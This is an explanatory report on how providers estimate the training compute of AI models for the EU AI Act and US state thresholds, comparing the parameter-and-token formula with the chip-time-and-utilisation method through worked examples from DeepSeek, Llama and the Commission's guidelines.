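# Estimating the training compute of AI models for legal thresholds: the architecture-based and hardware-based methods

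## What has to be counted, and for which threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws now attach duties to a model once that total passes a fixed threshold, including the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and newer laws in California and New York. A company that puts such a model on the market (the "provider" in the AI Act) has to work out whether the model passes the threshold, often before training has begun.

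Providers estimate training compute because no tool gives them the figure they need for the legal thresholds. Engineers use software tools called profilers to measure what a program does on a chip, but in Epoch AI's 2022 guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues reported that none of the profilers they tried could handle a training run. The tools overcounted, undercounted or skipped some operations. Even a perfect count would not settle the legal question, because under the EU rules whether an operation counts depends on what it was for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate compute. The architecture-based method starts from the model's design and the amount of training data, while the hardware-based method starts from the number of chips, how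 long they ran and how much of their top speed they achieved.

### Operations, parameters, tokens and passes

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. In this report, FLOP always refers to a count of operations, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s, so one H100 at full speed would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations.

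A result can double or halve depending on how a multiplication and the addition that follows it are counted. Chips usually carry out the two as one combined instruction. Epoch AI counts that instruction as two FLOP, in line with chipmakers' data sheets, but some profilers count it as one.

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are often pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies the numbers that represent each token by the parameters and adds up the products, layer after layer, to predict the next token. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for every token.

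Training then compares the prediction with the token that came next. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how each parameter should change to make the error smaller. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, because every layer needs two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which carries the calculation back to the layer before. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone, or about six FLOP per parameter. Generating text takes only forward passes and changes no parameters, but it still uses a lot of compute, because models now write much of the material that other models train on.

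### Two methods made for comparing published models

Both methods go back to a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, now published as OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. It charted how fast the compute behind landmark AI results had grown. They counted operations directly when a paper described the model in enough detail. Otherwise, they estimated compute from the number of chips and the training time, assuming that the chips had run at about a third of their peak speed. They aimed to be right within a factor of two to three, which was accurate enough for a chart on which compute grew 300,000-fold.

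Sevilla and colleagues turned the approach into a manual four years later, again for researchers who wanted to compare models from published papers. Sevilla then helped to write *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the two methods to the AI Act for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Its recommendations do not bind the Commission, which departed from them on several points. Legal use requires more accuracy than research did, because an error of a factor of two barely shows on a chart of historical trends but can decide whether a company has to notify a regulator.

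### What each threshold triggers

The EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, was chosen by the Commission and does not appear in the Act. It serves as an indication that a model is "general-purpose", because training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The model must also be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. Its actual capabilities take precedence over the compute figure, so a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose, and a system trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech does not. Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

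The Act itself sets the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 52 also requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

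Because of that last clause, the European Commission expects providers to estimate the full total before pre-training, the long first run on bulk data that gives a model its general abilities. Companies allocate chips well before that run starts, so they can make the estimate in time. A provider whose forecast is below 10^25 has to keep tracking the figure for the rest of the model's life, since later training can push it over the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider arrived at it. Providers file it through an online platform called EU SEND, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it carries the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate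 a model below the threshold on other criteria.

Under a third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose pre-training Erben and colleagues put at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold would be around 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. They estimate that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning of the model (further training on example answers) took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the pre-training figure. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold, and the Commission concedes that few modifications would currently meet it.

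Modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a third of the relevant threshold instead. This fallback is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. For a model of Llama's size, the fallback is roughly a quarter of the threshold that applies when the original compute is known or estimated, so a modifier with a large budget has good reason to estimate it.

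These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

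The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will enforce it according to its own reading. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the text of 18 July 2025. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that the current threshold includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

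Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already use a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts integer as well as floating-point operations, and adds the compute used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. Amendments agreed when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 brought its text close to SB 53's. Neither law prescribes a method for estimating compute.

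### Which operations belong in the total

Before choosing a method, a provider has to decide which compute to count. Annex A.1 of the guidelines gives two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The 10^25 threshold uses a wider, cumulative figure. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes this as the computation used across activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The Commission does not give a complete list, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. A total calculated for the 10^23 threshold may therefore be too low for the 10^25 threshold, even for the same model.

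The table sets the Commission's treatment of the cumulative figure beside the one that the JRC study proposed.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | In | In |
| Private synthetic data | In, with discarded samples | Out if other models could reuse it |
| Public synthetic data | Out | Out |
| Models whose weights the provider merges | In | In, with any shared base counted once |
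| Existing models built into a mixture-of-experts model | In | Only the largest of them |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Out | Out |
| Training a parent model for distillation, or a reward model | Out | Mostly out |

The guidelines also exclude model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as long as they serve only to diagnose. Recomputed activations are excluded too. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them again. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recalculate them later. The industry's reason for excluding this repeated work, set out in Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, is that it saves memory without adding capability. The chips still perform the operations, so anyone who estimates compute from chip time has to subtract them.

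Sources give different reasons for excluding failed experiments. In 2022, Epoch AI advised against counting trial runs, partly because published papers seldom report them. That is a sound reason for an outside researcher, but it doesn't apply to a provider with its own records. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, argues that information from discarded branches does not explicitly enter the final model. The Commission similarly says that such work improves a model only through lessons that humans learn from it. This is reasonable, but the provider decides which runs were exploratory, and a regulator would need the run records to check.

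The Commission counts the compute used to generate rejected samples, but not the compute used in failed experiments. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider had to generate them all to find those ten. The Commission counts none of that compute if the provider abandons the whole batch as a failed trial.

### The dispute over synthetic data

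Generating training samples can take more compute than training on them. Suppose the model that generates the samples has as many parameters as the model in training. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the provider keeps one sample in ten, generation takes about 20 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, more than three times the compute needed to train on that token.

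Erben and colleagues would leave most of this out. Under their test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The games that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn Go meet the second criterion. The system used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, and the games were of little use to any other model. They consider a stock of synthetic text different because the provider can store it, sell it or train other models on it. In their view, this makes it more like a data set written by people, and the effort of producing those data sets isn't counted.

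They have practical reasons too. An auditor can hardly tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. The share of rejected samples varies so much that identical data may have taken very different amounts of compute to generate. UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems with undisclosed compute. A company that generates its own data would also report more compute than a competitor that bought the same data.

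The Commission's position has the stronger legal basis, since Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation by name, as the study acknowledges. The varying rejection rate is a weak objection when a provider generates its own data, because the provider can count every sample it made, including those it rejected. The objection is stronger for private data bought from a vendor, because the provider would have to find out or guess how much the vendor discarded. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. Read literally, this exemption lets a provider remove the compute used to generate a data set from its total by publishing the data set.

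How existing models are counted can matter even more. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models seems to add little new capability. The Commission's rule would count all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues admit that their version would let a developer hide compute in many slightly smaller models, though they saw no sign of anyone doing so.

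### Leaving out the small items

The study's other departure is a cut-off below which operations could go without detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks about them. It applies to operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. Erben and colleagues derived the figure from 23 comparisons of the two estimation methods, whose results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Averaging the two estimates reduces that to a factor of about 1.18, or 18%, which they rounded up to 20%. They reason that operations smaller than the uncertainty of the estimate are not worth documenting when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

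The guidelines contain no such cut-off, although they accept an overall error of 30%. The Commission's choice looks right, because an omission, unlike an ordinary error, always lowers the total. If a provider left out 19% of the compute for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, its estimate would be 0.97 × 10^25, below the 10^25 threshold.

Items that use little compute can still have a significant effect. According to the study, the Chinese company DeepSeek used around 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the training after pre-training that gave the model its reasoning ability. If that phase had used slightly less compute, it would have fallen below the cut-off.

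## Estimating from parameters and tokens

For a standard language model, the architecture-based method comes down to one line, which the European Commission prints in its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute in FLOP, C, can be estimated as 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, splits this total into 2PD for the forward pass and 4PD for the backward pass.

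### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of six from a single matrix. A matrix with n rows and m columns has n × m parameters and receives each token as a list of n numbers. To get one output, the computer multiplies each of the n inputs by a parameter and adds the products, which takes about 2n operations. The matrix has m outputs, so the forward pass takes about 2nm operations per token, or two per parameter.

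The backward pass starts from m numbers, one per output, that measure how the training error would change if that output changed. The computer multiplies each of these numbers by each of the n inputs to find how the error depends on each parameter, and adds the results to a running total for the batch, which takes 2nm operations. It then multiplies the m numbers by the matrix to find how the error depends on each input, which takes another 2nm. With the 2nm from the forward pass, the total is 6nm operations per token, or six per parameter.

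The formula leaves out the step that updates the parameters. This update happens once per batch, and a batch can hold millions of tokens (about 16 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), so it adds very little computation per token.

The Commission works several examples without naming the models. Its Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

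This is below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters (600 million) but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23.

D has to include repeated tokens. Model G's data set held 61 billion tokens, but its developer trained it on the data 164 times (each pass is called an epoch), for a total of about 10 trillion tokens and roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the data set as D would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

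Which parameters to count in P is also debatable. Language models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in their vocabulary. Looking up an embedding takes no arithmetic, although using the similar table that turns the model's output into a prediction does. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that, of the two best-known studies of how performance grows with compute, one left these parameters out of P and the other counted them. The Commission counts them. The choice hardly matters for a very large model, but in a model with about a billion other parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can add a sixth to P.

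For Llama 3.1 405B and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP quoted in the previous section. This is about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues compare it with. Both figures are far above 10^25, so the error does not change whether the model exceeds that threshold.

### Parameters that do less work

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts add no computation for that token, so P must be the number of active parameters.

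DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, shows how much depends on this. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, its layers typically have 256 experts, of which eight work on any given token, plus one that works on every token. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

- Active parameters: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
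- Total parameters: 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is correct and well below the systemic-risk threshold. The second is 18 times too high, which puts it far above the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the guidelines define P as the total number of parameters. They restrict the formula to "some dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token, but give no version for mixture-of-experts models.

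Overestimating a model's training compute can also lead a company to miss a legal obligation. Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies DeepSeek-V3 becomes a provider if the modification uses more than about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that based its estimate on total parameters instead of active parameters would put the threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and could wrongly conclude that it isn't a provider.

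Modifiers also often freeze part of a model, meaning that they leave some of its parameters unchanged while training the rest. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass, and the backward pass still has to go through it to reach trained layers nearer the input. The computer skips only the calculation of how that parameter should change, so the cost falls from six operations to four. The total per token is therefore four times all the parameters plus two times the trained ones. Training 7 billion parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 294 billion operations per token, compared with 420 billion for training all of it. (If all the frozen layers come before the first trained one, the backward pass can stop early, and they cost only two operations per parameter.)

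Erben and colleagues suggest one correction that looks wrong. For some experimental models, such as BitNet, that store each parameter in a single bit, they propose cutting the factor of six to as little as 0.16. They divide six by 38 because BitNet's operations use 38 times less energy than ordinary ones. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. They themselves recommend counting operations equally whatever their numerical precision, as does the Commission.

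### Long contexts

The formula also leaves out some of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. The omitted part depends on the context length, which is the amount of text the model processes at once, and the parameter count does not reflect it.

Let c be the context length in tokens and w the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Comparing a token with one earlier token takes about 2w operations, and mixing in that earlier token's information takes another 2w. On average, half the context comes before any given token, so attention adds about 2cw operations per token in each layer. A standard layer has about 12w² parameters, which take 24w² operations in the forward pass. Attention therefore adds this fraction to the cost:

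2cw / 24w² = c / 12w

The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass for both parts, so the fraction is the same for training as a whole. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the same expression. It drops the attention term because it mostly studies models whose width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. *How To Scale Your Model* gives c / 8w, because it counts attention over the full context for every token and assumes a layer with more parameters.

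The Commission's guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, but footnote 13 states the condition differently. Under the footnote, a model is large enough if its number of *parameters* is significantly larger than a twelfth of the context length. "Parameters" is almost certainly a mistake for "width". At a context of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,900. Practically every language model has more parameters than that, so the footnote as written excludes almost none, whereas a condition on width would exclude the many small models that are much narrower than 10,900.

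The table compares Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, with a hypothetical small model that has 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and about 1.2 billion parameters. The last column uses the mix of context lengths that Erben and colleagues report for Llama, with about 5% of training at 131,000 tokens and the rest at about 8,000.

| Model | Added by attention at 8,000 tokens | At 131,000 tokens | With Llama's mix |
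|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 67% | 7% |
| Small model | 33% | 533% | 58% |

For Llama, the extra 7% accounts for the whole gap between the short formula and the detailed count. For the small model, the effect can be large enough to put it over the legal threshold of 10^23 FLOP. If it trains on 10 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but the total with attention is about 1.1 × 10^23. This error is almost twice the 30% that the Commission allows, and a provider could make it while following the footnote exactly.

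The fraction c / 12w assumes ordinary attention. DeepSeek-V3 uses a variant that saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that when the model generates text, attention requires as much arithmetic as the parameters do at a context of around 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. A provider with an unusual design has to count the operations for that design.

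### Text that the model writes

So far, D has covered the tokens that the model learns from. When a model generates tokens for training, each token takes about two operations per parameter. Unless the data is public, this compute also counts towards the 10^25 threshold, including the compute used for discarded samples.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful attempts more likely, relies heavily on generated text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to work through an example. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all. The company scored the answers with simple rules, mainly for correctness. Training ran for 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers.

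Each token in those answers cost about ten operations per active parameter:

- two to write it
- two to run it through a frozen copy of the model, which kept training from drifting too far
- six to train on it

With 37 billion active parameters, that makes 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the total was about 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of the pre-training compute. If every answer had reached the maximum length that DeepSeek allowed (32,768 tokens, later 65,536), the total would have been 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.4%. Counting the compute for attention over such long answers would raise both estimates.

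This is far below the 20% that Erben and colleagues reported for R1's post-training. They took that number from Epoch AI, which made its estimate before DeepSeek had disclosed the details. Epoch had to guess how many answers the model wrote per step, so it assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in an earlier DeepSeek paper. That is 128 times the real number of answers. Epoch called this the biggest source of uncertainty in its calculation, but the example it gave was a twofold error. DeepSeek's later figures for chip time also contradict the 20%, since creating R1 from V3 took about 5.5% as many chip-hours as Epoch estimates for V3's pre-training.

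The correction weakens the case for the study's proposed 20% cut-off, because the training that gave R1 its reasoning ability would have fallen well below it.

R1 is also an early example, and the share has grown since. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reported that OpenAI scaled up reasoning training about tenfold between o1 and o3. At that pace, Epoch expected reasoning training to catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" from ever-larger pre-training to large amounts of reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute in reinforcement learning than in the pre-training of its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat*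 (2026). Digital Applied is a marketing-minded source and Composer 1.5 is a single model, so the same may not hold for every leading developer. But a provider that applied 6PD to a model like Composer 1.5 and counted only the pre-training tokens would miss more than half of the total. If pre-training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate would fall below the 10^25 threshold even though the model's total compute exceeded 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

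The formula still works for these models if the provider applies it to each phase separately and adds the results. The provider needs a record of everything the model generated. For instance, when DeepSeek built a data set to fine-tune R1, it sampled several answers per question and kept only correct ones, about 600,000 reasoning examples. The estimate depends on how many answers the model generated, including the discarded ones, and the finished data set doesn't contain that number.

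### A slip of a factor of 6,400

Counting by hand also invites plain mistakes, and a result in scientific notation rarely looks wrong. Epoch AI's 2022 guide contains a good example.

It concerns a convolutional layer, a type common in image models. Such a layer slides small grids of parameters, called filters, across an image, so it uses each parameter many times and the rule of two operations per parameter fails. Epoch's example has images of 400 × 400 pixels with five values per pixel, and 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 that move two pixels at a time. The formula in the guide's own table gives

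2 × 5² × 5 × 400 × 400 × 16 / 2² = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP per image.

The worked example squares the height and width of the image and leaves out the size of the filter:

2 × 400² × 400² × 5 × 16 / 2² = 1.024 × 10^12 FLOP per image.

The second figure is 6,400 times too high. The first figure matches the result of another of Epoch's rules, that a forward pass takes about twice as many operations as the network has connections. The layer has 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 outputs, each connected to 125 inputs, which makes 80 million connections and 1.6 × 10^8 operations.

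Because of this error, Epoch also ignores the next layer, which takes 1.3 × 10^9 FLOP per image. That looks negligible beside the wrong figure for the first layer, but is about eight times the correct one. Correcting the error reduces the total for the training run from 7.9 × 10^18 to about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, a factor of 700. Epoch AI has since repeated the wrong formula in the reference table of *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models. Language models without convolutional layers are unaffected, but a provider that used the formula for the image-processing part of a larger model could get a badly wrong estimate.

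### What the method needs and what it offers

A full estimate requires the number of active parameters and tokens for every phase of training, as well as the context lengths, any frozen parameters and the amount of generated text. Developers often treat their designs and the size of their data sets as trade secrets, which is one reason Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method as the main one for regulation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates usually involve a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

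Providers know their own designs, so secrecy is much less of an obstacle to their calculations than to outsiders' estimates or required disclosures. The architecture-based method lets a provider estimate compute before training starts, as the Commission expects, because the planned model size and number of tokens are enough for a first estimate. The provider can also use it to attribute compute to each phase and technique. Erben and colleagues concede that only this method can do so in detail, because when chips run several jobs at once, it isn't possible to tell from the chips which operations belonged to which job. The Commission counts some activities and excludes others, so a provider will need that breakdown even if it calculates its total from chip time.

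## Estimating from chips, time and utilisation

The European Commission gives the formula for the hardware-based method as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average share of the peak that the chips achieved.

The Commission works this through for its Model B, an image generator with a billion parameters. The model's developer reported 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. That figure is already N × L, because 100 chips running for 2,000 hours provide the same chip time as 1,000 chips running for 200. The Commission uses a peak of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s and assumes a utilisation of 50%:

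200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23, which is also its threshold for general-purpose models. The chip time comes from the developer, and the peak is close to the 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s on Nvidia's data sheet. The 50% utilisation is only an assumption, and at anything below about 46%, Model B falls under the threshold. At 40%, the default that Epoch AI suggested in 2022 for models other than language models, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

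### Counting chip time

Providers can take N and L from their own records. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts because chip time is expensive. But full logs for every chip would be unwieldy, because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, the average utilisation and the total running time.

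If the number of chips changes during training, the Commission's approach is to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. A run on 8,000 chips for 30 days and then 16,000 chips for 60 days takes 240,000 + 960,000 = 1.2 million chip-days.

For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works only if all the types achieve about the same utilisation. Suppose a provider uses 1,000 A100s at 50% of their peak and 1,000 of the faster H100s at 35%. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives a total about 10% too high, because the faster chips have the lower utilisation. Calculating the compute for each type separately avoids the error and takes little extra work.

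Outsiders often have to guess details that developers don't report. When a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI infers it from the developer and the year (Google tends to use its own chips, for example). For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch knew only that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s. It assumed a utilisation of 30% and, because a large company had trained the model in 2020, a 16-bit number format. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. MedBERT, a medical model, trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. Epoch says these two missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

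### Peak speed and number formats

A chip has several peak speeds because it can store numbers in several formats. Shorter formats are less precise but faster. An H100 can perform up to 989 × 10^12 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 × 10^12 for 8-bit numbers, each marked with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, explains in *H100* that these figures apply "with sparsity" and that the ordinary speeds are half as high. Sparsity here means setting half of the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip those multiplications. In 2022, Epoch AI considered this relevant only to running finished models. A provider that copies the 16-bit figure from the product page will therefore double its estimate, and the mistake is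 hard to spot because 1,979 × 10^12 is also the correct 8-bit speed without sparsity.

To work out how many operations the chips performed, a provider needs their peak speed for the format it used. This is true even though the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit format and kept attention and some other parts at higher precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives pre-training time as 2.664 million H800 chip-hours, or about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit and 8-bit peaks. The table shows the compute estimates for different choices of peak and utilisation.

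| Peak speed | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 40%, assumed | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit, 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 40%, assumed | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit, 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 19%, from DeepSeek's reported speed | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The second row is too high by a factor of about two, even though it uses the peak for the main training format. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), each chip achieved 385 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak but only 19% of the 8-bit peak. A typical utilisation figure such as 40% comes mostly from 16-bit training. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak without doubling the speed of everything else the chips have to do.

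DeepSeek calculated its reported 39% utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Combining that percentage with the 8-bit peak would repeat the error in the second row. H and U have to refer to the same peak, whichever one a provider chooses.

DeepSeek also gives a higher speed of 432 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The higher speed counts attention as if every token were compared with the whole context, including later tokens. The lower speed excludes those unnecessary comparisons, so it is the better basis for an estimate.

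When several models share the same chips and use different formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total, because the smallest format has the highest peak and the rule applies it to all the chip time. If chips spend 90% of their time training in 16-bit and 10% generating text in 8-bit, at equal utilisation, the estimate is 82% too high, well outside the Commission's 30% margin. For a single model that mixes formats, they advise looking only at the matrix multiplications, since the other operations are negligible.

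### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip's data sheet gives its speed when it never has to wait. In practice, chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, and for earlier steps in the calculation to finish. Large models increase this waiting because they have to be spread over many chips.

Communication and idle time used some of the chips' capacity in DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to communication between chips. Chips also sat idle for about two seconds of a 19.9-second training step because the next piece of work hadn't reached them. Chip failures have a much smaller effect. They interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues put the loss of utilisation at only about 1%.

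In 2022, Epoch AI suggested assuming 30% utilisation for large language models and 40% for other networks. It now gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. If the true figure lies between 30% and 50%, a provider that assumes 40% will be wrong by at most 25% of its estimate, which is within the Commission's margin. If the range is 20–60%, the error can reach 50%. A default figure is therefore a weak basis for a legal estimate near a threshold. Before training starts, a provider can get a better figure by measuring utilisation in the smaller test runs that developers carry out anyway.

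Each training phase also needs its own utilisation figure. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the bottleneck when the model generates text is memory access rather than arithmetic. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of generation, so its utilisation can be much lower than in pre-training. Suppose a reinforcement learning phase takes 500,000 H100-hours. Using a pre-training utilisation of 40% would give an estimate of 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but if the chips averaged only 10%, the total would be 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

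### Three measurements called utilisation

Engineers use the word "utilisation" for at least three measurements, and only one of them gives the figure that the guidelines require.

*Model FLOP utilisation* (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's design requires, while *hardware FLOP utilisation* counts every operation the chips perform, including those that recompute activations. The Commission excludes recomputed activations, so MFU is the right choice.

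The gap between hardware utilisation and MFU depends on how much the provider recomputes. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the operations per token from six per parameter to eight, so hardware utilisation is a third higher than MFU. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) tested repeating only the parts that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. Compared with full recomputation, this cut the time per training step on a model with 530 billion parameters from 49 to 38 seconds, with an MFU of 56% and a hardware utilisation of 57%. The slower runs with full recomputation imply an MFU of about 43% and a hardware utilisation of about 58%. A provider that used the 58% to estimate the compute of the slower version would overestimate it by a third, so a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to exceed 10^25.

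The third measurement is the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi display (a GPU is the type of chip most developers train on). It is the share of time in which the chip is running any program. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure can be high while the chip is mostly waiting for memory or for other chips. If the tool displays 95% while MFU is 40%, using the displayed figure makes the estimate 2.4 times too high. The Commission's wording makes this mistake easy, because it defines U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", the term these tools use, although the formula makes sense only if U is a share of peak speed.

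### Why measured MFU gives no second opinion

Another drawback of MFU is that engineers need an operation count to calculate it. They measure how many tokens the cluster processes per second, multiply that by the number of operations the model's design requires per token, and divide the result by the cluster's peak speed.

Let F be the number of operations per token, which is about 6P for a standard language model. Training on D tokens requires F × D operations. At full speed, N chips could perform N × L × H operations in the same time, so

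MFU = (F × D) / (N × L × H)

Using this as U in the hardware formula gives

C = N × L × H × (F × D) / (N × L × H) = F × D

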